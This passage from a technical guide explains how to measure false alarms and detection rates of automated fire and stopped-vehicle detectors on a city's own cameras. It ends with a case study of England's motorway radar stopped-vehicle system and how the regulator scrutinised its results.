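The illustrative city receives 50 false alarms a day on average. If the cameras' errors were independent, the daily count would stay between 30 and 70 on all but one or two days a year. But cameras in one city share the same sun and weather, so the same yearly total could instead come as about 300 alarms on each of 60 foggy or stormy days, with none on the rest.

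False alarms can also arrive much more suddenly. If 60 cameras face west and the setting sun triggers a false alarm on each of them within 15 minutes, an alarm arrives every 15 seconds on average. A crew or an operator who could easily handle 50 alarms spread over a day can't handle 60 in 15 minutes, and an alarm for a real fire during that time may have to wait behind the false ones.

A test in good conditions does not show how many false alarms a detector would raise across a city. In the camera-tampering tests, a simple method based on changes in the image histogram (the number of pixels at each brightness) raised no false alarms in 8.6 hours of footage from ground cameras. On footage with camera shake, bad weather, moving cameras and air turbulence, it raised 46 per camera-hour.

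When many cameras raise alarms together, grouping the alarms by area and time is safer than ignoring them, as long as someone still looks at each group. Ignoring them would remove false alarms caused by a sunset, but it could also hide a large fire whose smoke many cameras can see.

Real fires also cluster in time. The National Fire Chiefs Council's *Wildfires are placing growing pressure on firefighters and emergency response* (2026) reports 716 wildfires in England and Wales by late July, nearly 400 of them in July. If half of the illustrative city's yearly fires occurred in one month, about one alarm in 70 would be real that month and one in 740 during the rest of the year. A yearly average can therefore understate the share of alarms that are real in a dry July and overstate it in a foggy November.

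### False calls that fire services already handle

Fire services in England already attend more false alarms than fires. In the year to September 2025, they attended 251,479 fire false alarms and 177,219 fires, so about 59% of these call-outs found no fire, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (2026). Alarm systems and other fire equipment caused two thirds of the false alarms.

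Automatic alarms alone do worse. *The economic cost of unwanted automatic fire alarms* (Tannous) reports that about 97% of call-outs to them in New South Wales from 2008 to 2018 were unwanted. That is still roughly one real alarm in 33, far better than one in 400. To match that rate, each of the 500 cameras could raise only about one false alarm every four months.

If a crew answered every alarm, the illustrative city would add 18,250 false call-outs a year, about 7% of England's current total. Greater London's fire service attended about 50,700 false alarms in the year to March 2018, the most of any fire service in England.

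The number of false alarms a fire service can tolerate depends on what each one triggers. According to Watts (2022), in *Trends in fire false alarms and fire false alarm policies*, some English services respond to automatic alarms as they would to a confirmed fire, while some send fewer or different vehicles. Others wait for an emergency call or a second alarm in the same property (a "double knock"). Services with rules of this kind attended fewer false alarms, though Watts cautions that the rules may not be the only cause.

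A double knock would work less well for cameras if it only required two of them to agree, because two cameras facing the same sunset can make the same mistake at the same time.

Some fire services also charge for repeated false call-outs. Humberside Fire and Rescue Service charges organisations at least £430.75 an hour in 2025/26, starting from the fourth false call-out to the same premises in 12 months (*Call out charges*). A camera with 0.1 false alarms a day would reach its fourth in 40 days.

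### What a false call costs

Published figures for the cost of false alarms differ widely because they include different costs. *Economic and social cost of fire* (Pickering, Beall and Phillips, 2023) puts the direct cost of a false fire call in England at £150 in 2019/20 prices. This covers crew time, the control room and running costs such as fuel, but not the cost of keeping crews trained and ready. Merseyside Fire and Rescue Service's *Unwanted Fire Signals* gives a national figure of up to £1 billion a year, which includes costs to businesses. In Sussex County, Delaware, a 2025 report on fire service finances estimated about $1,880 per automatic alarm response, according to WBOC's *Indian River Volunteer Fire Company pushes for automatic alarm reduction*.

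The £150 is reasonable for one extra call on a quiet day but too low for 50 a day, when a city would need more crews or have to accept slower responses to real fires. In Malay Mail's *Not funny* (2026), Malaysia's fire chief, Nor Hisham Mohammad, says the main concern about false calls is that the area around a station has no cover while its engines are out on one. BERL's *Economic cost of unwanted fire alarms* (2019) found that the burden also varies by station, with unwanted alarms making up between 30% and 90% of all calls at individual stations in New Zealand.

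### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if the probability that it is real exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of a needless response and *L* is the loss that a response to a real alarm prevents.

Pickering and colleagues estimate the average cost of a road vehicle fire at £17,700. Suppose, very generously, that a camera alarm prevents all of it. If a needless dispatch costs £150, sending a crew breaks even when the probability that the alarm is real is 150 / 17,850, or about one in 119. In the illustrative city, only one alarm in 407 is real. Sending a crew to every alarm would cost £2.7 million a year in false calls and prevent at most £0.8 million in damage. Small outdoor fires cost £800 on average, so more than five false calls per real fire would cost more than the damage prevented.

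The same costs can determine the threshold. For each candidate, the deployer adds the yearly loss from missed fires to the yearly cost of false alarms, *E*(1 − *d*)*L* + 365*NfC*, and picks the lowest total. Here is an invented example for the 500 cameras, with a loss of £17,700 per missed fire. One cost column assumes that every alarm sends a crew, and the other that someone only glances at the image, at £1 a time:

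| Threshold | Fires missed | False alarms | Yearly cost, crew sent | Yearly cost, image viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 18,250 | £2,826,000 | £107,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,825 | £451,000 | £179,000 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 183 | £381,000 | £354,000 |
| No detector | 50 | 0 | £885,000 | £885,000 |

If every alarm sends a crew, the highest threshold is best, and a threshold of 0.3 is worse than having no detector. If someone looks at the image first, the lowest threshold is best, but the image-viewed column assumes that the viewer never makes a mistake, which is too optimistic. A city could also use two thresholds, a low one for showing images to an operator and a high one for automatic responses.

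The deployer has to measure the detection rate and the number of false alarms at each threshold, because confidence scores aren't probabilities. A break-even probability of one in 119 therefore doesn't mean the threshold should be 0.0084.

An average loss is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose an early alarm in a road tunnel could prevent £1 million in deaths and damage, and each false call still cost only £150. Responding would then be worthwhile even if only one alarm in about 6,700 were real. Closing the tunnel for every alarm would raise the cost of a false call considerably. A tunnel therefore needs its own calculation and probably its own threshold.

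## How should a deployer test a detector on its own cameras?

The deployer should run the complete system on its own cameras without letting the alarms trigger anything, and count the false alarms. Ordinary footage offers many chances for false alarms but contains almost no fires, so the deployer should also collect examples of real events, or stage some, to find out what the system misses. It should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and switch on alarms only at cameras that pass.

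Even professionally installed systems need testing on the deployer's own cameras. CETU, France's state tunnel engineering centre, tested incident detection in more than 40 road tunnels between 2011 and 2023, and performance fell noticeably short of what the operators expected (CETU guide, *Détection automatique d'incidents par analyse d'images en tunnel routier*, 2025).

### Write down the task and the pass marks

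The plan starts with a list of cameras that records each one's height, lens, resolution and lighting, which lanes it watches, and whether operators can turn it. A second list covers the conditions in which the alarms will run, such as night, rain, low sun, fog and snow. SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), the Slovenian edition of the international standard for testing video analytics, includes a table of environmental scenarios that could serve as a checklist.

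The deployer also needs to define each event exactly. A dispatcher, rather than the supplier, should decide whether a charcoal grill or a smoking exhaust counts as a fire. CETU advises keeping the list of events short because each type adds its own false alarms. It recommends detecting stopped vehicles and fires throughout a tunnel, but fallen objects only in special cases.

The pass marks depend on what an alarm triggers. CETU's guide values for tunnels are a detection rate of 80% to 98%, a maximum delay of 2 to 20 seconds, and at most 0.025 to 0.150 false alarms per camera per day for each type of event. With 100 cameras and two types of event, that allows 5 to 30 false alarms a day, which is manageable if an operator only has to glance at a picture but too many if each alarm sends out a fire crew.

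The team should agree before the test on how to count results that are hard to classify. If it decides after seeing them, it can turn a fail into a pass without noticing. For example, if the system reports a pedestrian as a slow vehicle, the label is wrong but the operator still looks at the right camera. CETU lets each tunnel operator decide whether to count such an alarm as true or false. An alarm that arrives after the maximum delay should count as a miss.

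### How many camera-days and how many events?

A test with no false alarms only puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of *f* per camera-day, the probability of seeing none in *T* camera-days is e^(−*fT*). This falls to 5% when *fT* is about 3, so a test without a false alarm shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*T*. To show a rate under 0.01 a day, the deployer needs 300 camera-days without a false alarm. The camera-tampering test had none in 9.09 camera-hours, or 0.38 of a camera-day, so its 95% upper limit was 7.9 false alarms a day.

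If false alarms occur during the test, it has to run longer. Showing a rate under 0.01 false alarms per camera-day takes about 475 camera-days if there is one false alarm and about 1,700 if there are ten.

Strict pass marks require a lot of test data. In the illustrative city with 500 cameras, half the fire alarms would be real only if each camera raised no more than about one false alarm every 11 years. Showing that a detector meets this limit takes about 12,000 camera-days with no false alarms.

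The same reasoning applies to misses. If a detector finds 95% of events, the probability that it finds 59 out of 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A perfect score on 59 events therefore supports a detection rate above 95%. This table gives the number of events needed, at 95% confidence:

| Detection rate to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
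| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers are larger than many acceptance tests use. A sample result sheet in CETU's guide lists 28 detections in 33 fire tests. That 85% rate meets the sheet's 80% requirement, but the result supports only a true detection rate above about 71%. The same sheet lists 68 detections in 68 vehicle stops, which supports a true rate above 95%.

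### Why 2,000 frames may be worth only 65

These calculations assume independent observations, and frames from one camera aren't independent. They share the same lamps, trees and viewing angle, so a detector that is wrong on one frame is more likely to be wrong on the next. With *n* frames in total, *m* frames per camera and a correlation *ρ* between errors on the same camera, the effective sample size is:

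*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If a deployer labels 100 frames from each of 20 cameras, and frames from the same camera have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is the 2,000 frames divided by 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, or about 65 independent frames. Labelling another 2,000 frames from the same cameras raises this only to 66. Labelling 50 frames from each of 40 cameras instead raises it to 127 with the same 2,000 frames in total.

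Alve and Siddique dealt with the same problem in *Smart Surveillance*, which compared ways of triggering a recording. Their 5,800 test frames came from only seven video clips, so they calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole clips rather than frames. The resulting ranges were wide.

A deployer can estimate how much the false alarm rate depends on which cameras happened to be in the test by resampling those cameras. If the test used 100 cameras, a program draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the false alarm rate for that draw. It does this thousands of times and measures how much the rates vary. Weather that affects every camera at once adds uncertainty that this method doesn't capture, so the test also has to cover many different days.

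### Sample the hard hours on purpose

A good test of 300 camera-days covers every camera type and spreads the days across the seasons. Running 300 cameras for one day would cover only that day's weather, and running 10 cameras for a month would leave out most of the cameras.

Footage that reviewers will watch in full also needs a sampling plan. If fog is present 2% of the time, a random sample of 500 hours contains only about 10 foggy ones. The deployer can choose 100 foggy hours instead, as long as it then weights the results by how often fog occurs. Suppose a detector raises 0.01 false alarms per camera-day in clear weather and 2 in fog. The yearly average is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 2, or about 0.05 per camera-day. Fog causes 80% of the false alarms, and a test only in clear weather would have underestimated the rate by a factor of five.

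Labelling video to test alarms takes less work than labelling it for training because nobody has to draw boxes. Reviewers only need to record when an event started and ended, where it was and whether the camera could see it. They should do this without seeing the detector's output, because people tend to accept it, as the volunteers in Bengaluru mostly did. Alve and Siddique avoided this bias by marking events from sheets of still frames, one per second of video, that showed no detector output.

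Two people should label each clip independently, and a dispatcher can settle the disagreements. If some clips remain unclear, the deployer can calculate the result twice, once with them as real events and once without.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system runs on the live cameras and records its alarms without triggering any action. The test should include everything that will run in deployment, such as video compression, masks, persistence rules and cooldowns. The deployer should measure alarms and delays where an operator would see them. CETU notes that the complete system commonly performs worse than the detection software alone, because the network and the control-room software can delay an alarm.

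The deployer uses the first few weeks to tune the detector, including its threshold. It then freezes all the settings and restarts the count of false alarms on new footage. Otherwise it might adjust the settings until the 20 false alarms it has seen disappear, then report a false-alarm rate near zero for the same 20 nights.

French tunnels follow a similar order, although their alarms are already live at this stage. The installer usually adjusts the system in normal traffic for three months, and staged incidents then show whether the adjusted version meets its targets. If the installer changes anything on a camera during acceptance testing, CETU requires all of that camera's tests to be repeated.

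In shadow mode, a reviewer may open an alarm and see a fire that nobody has reported. The plan should say that the reviewer calls the fire service and records the call in the shadow-mode log. If the call became the official record of that fire, the fire would seem to have been in the emergency log before the detector found it.

### Misses leave no trace

Suppose reviewers check all 40 alarms from a month in shadow mode and find that 30 were false. They now know the false discovery rate, 75%, but not the detection rate. The system found every real event if there were 10 that month, but missed 90% of them if there were 100. Checking only the cases a test has flagged causes verification bias, and reviewing more alarms doesn't remove it.

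Counting every quiet hour as a correct result is also wrong. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* accepts a recording as free of events only after a full review or if an authoritative record confirms it, not just because there were no alarms or reported incidents.

Emergency call logs are the easiest way to find incidents the detector missed. The deployer lists every logged fire or breakdown that happened in view of a camera, then checks whether an alarm came in time. In tunnels, CETU suggests adding records from emergency telephones, opened safety doors and pollution sensors. If the logs contain 40 visible incidents and the system raised timely alarms for 30, it detected 75% of the *reported* incidents. People mostly report large and obvious events, so the true detection rate is probably lower.

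Watching complete recordings avoids this reporting bias but takes a lot of time. In the illustrative city, 20 vehicles a day break down in view of 500 cameras, or one per 600 camera-hours. Finding 59 breakdowns would mean watching about 35,000 hours of video, which would take more than 2,000 hours at 16 times normal speed. Fires are rarer, at one per ten camera-years. CETU calls full review the ideal method but says it is rarely feasible.

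Pooled testing can make reviewing faster. A reviewer looks at a group of images and records only whether the group contains a missed object. If 10% of groups of 50 contain one, the detector missed an object in about 0.2% of images. Anirudh and Turaga (2014), in *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector*, borrowed the idea from the study of disease, where a laboratory can test many samples together. They came close to the results of full labelling by viewing 5% to 10% of the data. The method suits stopped cars better than distant smoke, which would be invisible in a small picture.

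A review has to include random hours in which the detector found nothing, because checking only boxes that scored just below the threshold finds only some of the misses. *ContextShift (2026)* placed objects in altered surroundings and found that many lost their box completely, even at a threshold near zero. The remaining boxes had almost the same high confidence as before.

A second sensor, such as radar or a smoke-density meter, can also reveal misses. *Praktijktesten met AIDS* (Stokhof and Wit, 2021) describes a trial of automatic incident detection systems that Siemens staff ran in a Dutch tunnel. Since May 2020, the team has logged and checked every incident that any of the installed systems reported. It also ran staged tests on nights when the tunnel was closed. Comparing systems works best if they fail for different reasons. If a lorry hides a stopped car from both the camera and the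 radar, comparing their logs won't reveal the miss.

### Where to get enough fires and stopped vehicles

Few deployers will have 59 recordings of real events, so they usually have to combine several sources. Each is biased in its own way.

**Archived incidents** show real emergencies on the deployer's own cameras. But someone had to notice each one and save the video, so small or short events are missing. Privacy rules may also leave some archives nearly empty. French tunnel operators, for example, are allowed to keep video for at most a month.

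**Staged stops** test the complete system and can be run at every camera. In CETU's procedure, one pale and one dark car each stop in every lane near the camera, in the middle of its view, and at the far end. Each car stays for twice the permitted detection time. The tests usually take place in a tunnel closed to traffic, where no queue hides the car. On an open street, a deployer can instead use the stops that road patrols and maintenance crews routinely make. Their vans tend to be large and brightly coloured, so they are probably easier to detect than a broken-down car.

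**Supervised test fires** can use cold smoke, warm smoke or flames. Cold smoke from a machine is the simplest and looks like smoke from a failed lorry engine, but it doesn't rise and form layers as smoke from a hot fire does, and a thermal camera may not detect it. Warm smoke comes from a pan of burning fuel, which only trained professionals should handle. CETU recommends a test in view of each camera, ideally repeated three times in different positions, with an air speed below 2 metres a second. Testing three cameras once each is more informative than testing one camera three times.

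**Replayed footage** lets the deployer compare settings by running the same incident through the detector many times. It doesn't test the camera or the network. If the archived video is more heavily compressed than the live stream, replay can also make the detector look worse than it is.

**Synthetic footage**, such as smoke added to a street scene by computer, is cheap to produce and can cover dangerous events. But the person who creates it decides how visible the event is. The tampering detector in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection* found 71% of simulated events when its developers chose changes close to the levels it was designed to detect. On a public dataset of tampering simulated by other people, it found 41% of the 22 events it was meant to cover. A deployer should therefore vary the size and contrast of synthetic smoke until the detector fails, and use the result to decide where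 real tests are needed.

The deployer should report results from each source separately. A detection rate of 95% over 190 synthetic fires and 10 real ones could mean that the system missed all 10 real fires.

### Can software reduce the labelling?

Active testing reduces labelling by selecting the clips where the detector is most likely to be wrong. *Active Testing (2021)* warns that selecting clips this way biases the test result unless the calculation corrects for it.

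For example, suppose a deployer has 100,000 clips, of which 5,000 look doubtful. Reviewers label 500 doubtful clips and find 50 errors, then label 500 of the others and find one. The raw error rate is 51 in 1,000, or 5.1%. Scaled up, the 50 errors represent 500 among all the doubtful clips, and the single error represents 190 among the other 95,000, so the corrected rate is 690 in 100,000, or 0.69%. This estimate depends heavily on the single error. It would have been 0.50% if reviewers had found no errors among the other clips, and 0.88% if they had found two. When the detector misses an object and draws no box, the clip usually won't look doubtful, so active testing helps least with these misses, which are the hardest errors to find.

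Prediction-powered inference uses another model to label all the data, then corrects the resulting estimate with a small human-labelled sample. Suppose a vision-language model labels 70% of 10,000 alarms as false. On a random sample of 200 of those alarms, it labels 69% as false, while people label 75% as false. The deployer adds the 6-point difference to the original 70% and estimates that 76% of all the alarms were false.

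*Predictions as Surrogates (2025)* explains that the standard method assumes labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution. If people label only September alarms, the 6-point correction may be wrong for foggy November. The deployer can reweight the data, but then has to estimate the weights.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The combined method needed substantially fewer labels to produce reliable confidence intervals on tabular data and image classification. The same saving may not hold for rare fires on video, but the method looks useful for sorting large numbers of alarms.

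Other methods try to estimate accuracy without new labels. *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation (2023)* describes one that sets a confidence threshold on labelled data, then uses the share of predictions above it at a new site as the estimated accuracy. This fails badly in the situation that *ContextShift* found. If the detector misses half the objects but still gives the rest high scores, the estimate hardly changes.

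Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, also use the overlapping candidate boxes that a detector normally discards, and get better estimates than earlier methods. They developed their method on artificially corrupted images, so a deployer would have to check that it works for local fog and lamps. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) estimates the mAP of vehicle detectors from how much their boxes move when parts of the network's internal signals are removed. This method needs labelled images from nine other sources to learn that relationship.

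All such methods assume something about how the new site differs from the old one. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift (2026)*, the usual assumption is covariate shift, meaning that the images change but the rule for labelling them does not. The estimates can therefore fail if the city and the labelled data define "fire" differently.

The estimates are also too coarse to confirm a low false-alarm rate. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments (2026)*, most estimates from the better method were within 0.1 of the true error rate. At one image a second, 0.01 false alarms per camera-day is one for every 8.6 million images, and an estimate that can be wrong by 10 percentage points can't confirm a rate that low. It could still help a deployer decide which cameras to review first.

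### Decide camera by camera

A detector can perform well on average but fail on a few cameras, and good results on one camera are weak evidence that it will work on another. In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection*, a classifier trained on one camera found 89% of tampered frames there, with false alarms on 4.9% of normal frames. On a second camera, it found no tampering at any threshold that kept false alarms to 5%.

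Few tests last long enough to prove that each camera meets the pass mark. Ninety days without a false alarm on one camera only show that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.033 a day. A practical solution is to apply the pass mark to the combined results from all cameras and switch off any camera that is clearly worse than the rest.

### A worked plan for 100 cameras

A city wants alarms for stopped vehicles and fires on 70 street cameras and 30 tunnel cameras. An alarm will show a short clip to a control-room operator and do nothing else. The city tunes the system in August, fixes all settings on 31 August, and runs it in shadow mode for 90 days from 1 September. This gives 9,000 camera-days.

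| | Stopped vehicles | Fire and smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum delay | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Detection rate to show | Above 90% | Above 80%, tunnel only |
| Test | One staged stop per camera (100) | One test fire per tunnel camera (30) |
| Misses allowed | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms per camera-day to show | Under 0.1 | Under 0.01 |
| False alarms allowed in total | About 850 | 74 |
| A camera stays off if it has | 17 or more | 4 or more |

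The staged stops take place at the far end of each camera's view, half of them at night. The test fires alternate between warm smoke and flames. If a camera misses its event, the city can adjust and retest it, but the miss still counts towards the number allowed. Otherwise the city could repeat the tests until every camera passed.

A camera with a true rate of 0.01 false fire alarms a day has about a 1% chance of raising four or more in 90 days, while a camera with a rate of 0.1 has a 98% chance. The allowed totals are valid only if false alarms are independent, so the city also resamples whole cameras. A type of alarm fails if the upper end of the resulting range exceeds the pass mark.

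The city compares all emergency calls from the 90 days with the alarms. At one visible fire per ten camera-years, the street cameras will see only about two fires during the test. Even if the system finds both, this supports only a detection rate above 22%. The plan therefore lists what the test couldn't cover and limits the system accordingly:

| Gap in the test | Limit on the system |
|---|---|
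| Only about two real street fires | Street fire alarms may prompt an operator to look, but may not send a crew or replace emergency calls |
| No snow or summer haze | Alarms return to shadow mode in these conditions until the city has tested them |
| Only three days of dense fog | Operators see a warning that alarms are unreliable, and no alarm may close a lane |
| No stopped motorcycles or overturned vehicles | Operators may not treat a lack of alarms as proof that the road is clear |
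| Cameras tested in one position | Alarms stop when an operator turns the camera, and resume when it returns |

The software should apply as many of these limits as possible automatically, using data from weather stations and the cameras' position settings. An operator on a busy night shift may forget that the system wasn't tested in snow.

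## What happened when a road operator tested its stopped-vehicle alarms?

In 2022, by the strictest count, a new stopped-vehicle alarm on England's motorways missed about a third of stopped vehicles, and about three quarters of its alerts were false. Three years later, the national figures met every target. But nobody could check most of the alerts, and the figure for a single road was often based on so few vehicles that it could be wrong by 15 percentage points.

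The system uses radar, not a reused camera model, so its error rates don't apply to camera detectors. The testing is still a useful example because the operator has repeated it each year, and a public regulator has published and questioned the results.

### The alarm and its targets

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main A-roads, put the radars on motorways without a hard shoulder. A car that breaks down there between two emergency areas stops in live traffic. When the radar registers a stopped vehicle, the system automatically sets "Report of obstruction" on the signs upstream, so drivers see false alerts before anyone has checked them. An operator then looks through a camera and can close the lane.

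The company's targets were for the system to detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, take no more than 20 seconds to detect them, and keep false alerts below 15% of all alerts. The Office of Rail and Road, which monitors the company, reported in its *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (December 2022) that the targets partly reflected what the technology could do at the time. The company estimated that a system meeting them, even if it missed one stopped vehicle in five, would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8%.

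To test the system, the company takes 24 hours of recorded CCTV from each "scheme", a stretch of motorway upgraded as one project. Reviewers note every vehicle that stops and check whether the radar raised an alert, which gives the detection rate. They also check the footage for a stopped vehicle at each alert, which gives the false discovery rate.

The first tests covered 17 schemes:

| Region | Detected | Alerts that were false | Average time to detect |
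|---|---|---|---|
| East | 78.3% | 67.2% | 43.1 s |
| North West | 74.0% | 71.1% | 15.7 s |
| Midlands | 59.6% | 83.5% | 56.5 s |
| South East | 73.4% | 63.8% | 45.7 s |
| Yorkshire and North East | 79.6% | 70.2% | 64.8 s |
| **National** | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 s |

Only the North West met any target, and it met only the one for time. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because the regulator assumed the worst case when footage was inconclusive. The company also counted an alert as false if the vehicle was standing in a queue or had stopped briefly and driven on. Still, the regulator warned that such alerts added to operators' work, could make operators and drivers distrust the system, and could lead operators to miss real alerts.

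### A software fix and a new method in the same year

In the first half of 2023, National Highways changed the software to improve the radar's performance and filter out repeated alerts from queuing traffic. It tried the changes on three schemes first. The Office of Rail and Road's *ORR welcomes smart motorway technology improvements and will continue scrutinise* reports that the system detected 91% to 97% of stopped vehicles, 1% to 10% of alerts were false, and detection took 5.8 to 9.7 seconds on average.

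But the company had also changed its calculation to leave out alerts from beyond the radar's defined coverage area and alerts it could not fully verify on video. Either exclusion could improve the figures without improving the alarm. In a letter to the company, the regulator's chief executive urged caution for this reason and because the data came from only three sites (Larkinson, 2023, *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*).

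The regulator then asked the company to show that the software, rather than the new calculation method, had caused the improvement. The company took data from the three pilot schemes from before and after the fix and calculated the results with both the old and new methods. All three measures improved after the fix whichever method was used, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023). The regulator's staff also visited a control room and saw far fewer false alerts than on a similar visit in 2022.

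This is good evidence that the fix worked, but it doesn't show how well. Browne (2023) pointed out in *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable* that the regulator's report did not include the figures from the comparison. The company didn't repeat the exercise on the other schemes, because of the time and staff it would have taken. The national detection rate rose from 67.5% to 89%, but the public can't tell how much of that rise came from the software.

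A city that replaces its detector and its test in the same month will have the same problem. If it keeps the old footage and alert logs, which is inexpensive, it can recalculate the earlier results with the new method.

### The alerts that nobody could check

The 2023 tests covered 21 schemes and 3,850 alerts. The company classed 3,286 (85%) as unverified and excluded them, leaving a sample of 564.

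Most of these exclusions came from cameras that were pointing the wrong way when an alert came in, so an operator had to turn them. If the camera then showed a stopped car, the radar was almost certainly right, but its detection time was unknown. If the camera showed an empty road, the radar may have been wrong, or the car may have driven off before the camera turned (on one motorway, more than half of the verified stops lasted less than 135 seconds). Counting the first kind of case as a success while ignoring the second would overstate the system's performance, so the company used only cases in which it was certain.

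That reasoning is sound. Where a camera pointed before an alert doesn't depend on whether the alert was true, so the remaining cases are a fair sample if the places that cameras usually watch resemble the places they don't. The regulator accepted that the exclusions had no effect on safety, since operators respond to every alert the same way, but it was concerned that the company was leaving a lot of data unused, especially on vehicles in live lanes. Only 112 of the 564 cases were in live lanes, where a stopped vehicle is in the most danger. The detection rate there was 89%, the same as in emergency areas, but with 112 cases the true rate could be from about 82% to 94%.

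The regulator also described the 564 both as alerts and as the sample for the detection rate. A detection rate can't be calculated from alerts alone, because they leave out the stopped vehicles the system missed. In a later project, the company found that its terms were inconsistent, and it adopted standard ones in 2024.

The company has since reviewed some of the unverified cases. The Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, published in March 2025, reports that in the 2024 tests the radar had detected 69 of the 73 unverified stops that reviewers could assess, or 95%, compared with 86% of the verified ones. The regulator took this as further reassurance, but it is weak evidence because operators often turn a camera in response to an alert. Stops that the radar missed are therefore less likely to appear on the footage, so even a mediocre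 system would probably show a high detection rate.

In the same data, the exclusions could greatly affect the false-alert rate. Of the 2,180 alerts in 2024, 1,352 were unverified, though the company could link 378 of these to a stopped vehicle. If the other 974 were all false, 47% of all alerts were false. If none of them were, the rate was about 2%. The published figure of 6% is probably a much better guess than either extreme, but it is based on the assumption that alerts were false about as often in places that couldn't be seen as in places that could.

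Cities whose operators turn their cameras will run into this too. They can avoid much of it by leaving the cameras in one position on test days, or by putting up a few temporary fixed cameras.

### Passing nationally, failing locally

By 2025 the company could test all 25 schemes. The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) gives the national results:

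| | Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes tested | | 21 | 12 | 25 |
| Stopped-vehicle events | | 564 | 476 | 926 |
| Detected | At least 80% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| Alerts that were false | Under 15% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to detect | 20 s | 12.2 s | 12.9 s | 16.2 s |

The system met all three targets nationally, but six schemes had detection rates below 80%, two had too many false alerts and five were too slow on average. On 19 of the schemes, 2,092 of 3,129 alerts (67%) were still unverified.

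One of the six was part of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, where the radar detected 22 of 29 stopped vehicles, or 76%. If the true rate were 58%, the radar would detect about 17 of 29 vehicles on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so 22 would be just under two standard deviations above the average. If the true rate were 88%, the average would be 25.5 with a standard deviation of 1.75, and 22 would be about two standard deviations below it. Results further from the average than that are rare, so 22 out of 29 is compatible with any true rate from roughly 58% to 88%, and this stretch of road could be failing badly or passing comfortably.

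Another stretch of the M1 shows how much such results can jump about:

| Stretch | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 junctions 39–42 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 19 of 19 (100%) | 16 of 17 (94%) |
| M1 junctions 13–16 (one part) | 76% | 18 of 26 (69%) | 22 of 29 (76%) |

Junctions 39–42 had the lowest score of any scheme in 2023 and a perfect score a year later. Chance alone can also explain most of the failures in 2025. If every scheme had a true detection rate of 85% and 37 events, the average number, we would still expect four or five of the 25 to score below 80%.

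The shortfall at junctions 13–16 is harder to dismiss because that stretch missed the target three years running. Even so, it recorded 40 detections out of 55 over the last two years, and a result that low would happen about one time in eight if the true rate were exactly 80%. National Highways told the regulator that different equipment faults had affected the tests in 2023 and 2024 and that it had fixed them. That may be true, but a driver who breaks down during a fault is at the same risk whether or not the fault is new. The sensible response is to test that stretch for longer, and the company has planned extra monitoring at sites below target.

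So a poor result on one camera or road is a reason for a deployer to collect more data, and a good national average doesn't guarantee good results on any particular road. On the M1 between junctions 32 and 35a, detection took 47.5 seconds on average, more than twice the limit, even though the regulator says all the missed targets were close to the required level. The radar detected 13 vehicles there, 10 of them within 20 seconds. If those 10 took 10 seconds each, the other three took nearly three minutes on average.

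### Detected, but how soon and how much of the road?

The regulator also reports that, of the 786 stopped vehicles the radar detected in 2025, it detected 88% within 20 seconds. That is about 75% of all 926 vehicles that stopped. A missed detection is worse than a late one for someone in a broken-down car, so the 75% figure is more useful because it accounts for the vehicles the radar missed.

The trade magazine Highways had spotted the same problem in the 2023 results. The regulator wrote that 92% of stopped vehicles were detected within 20 seconds, but confirmed that this figure left out vehicles the systems missed. With those included, 11 of the 21 schemes detected fewer than 80% of stopped vehicles in time, and the worst detected 8 of 17.

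The radars should cover at least 95% of the lanes and emergency areas, and engineers check this with computer models and site surveys before installation. In 2023 the regulator found that the company had no robust way to notice if coverage shrank later, for instance because vegetation had grown in front of a radar. The company was still working on one in March 2026.

A detection rate can stay the same despite this kind of loss. If the system covers 95% of the road and detects 85% of the stops there, it detects about 81% of all stops. If trees cut the coverage to 85% and the company redrew its coverage map to match, the published rate would stay at 85%, but the system would detect only about 72% of all stops. A branch in front of a street camera has the same effect. A city should therefore publish the share of the road its cameras can see alongside the detection rate, and count a stop behind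 a new obstruction as a miss.

Even a true alert is often not an emergency. Of 1,089 stops the company studied from the 2023 tests, 35% were emergencies, 41% were not, and the cause of the rest was unknown. About three quarters of the stops lasted five minutes or less. The share of false alerts was low partly because vehicles stop often, with an average of 37 recorded stops per scheme per day, so it wouldn't carry over to something as rare as fire.

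### Who found the problems?

Most of these weaknesses became known because someone outside the company asked for the data. The regulator published the 2022 failures, demanded the before-and-after comparison and asked about the unverified alerts. *Highways* then obtained the 2023 results for individual schemes. Five schemes were below 80%, although the published regional averages had shown only one region below that level. The regulator's 2025 and 2026 reports list results by scheme.

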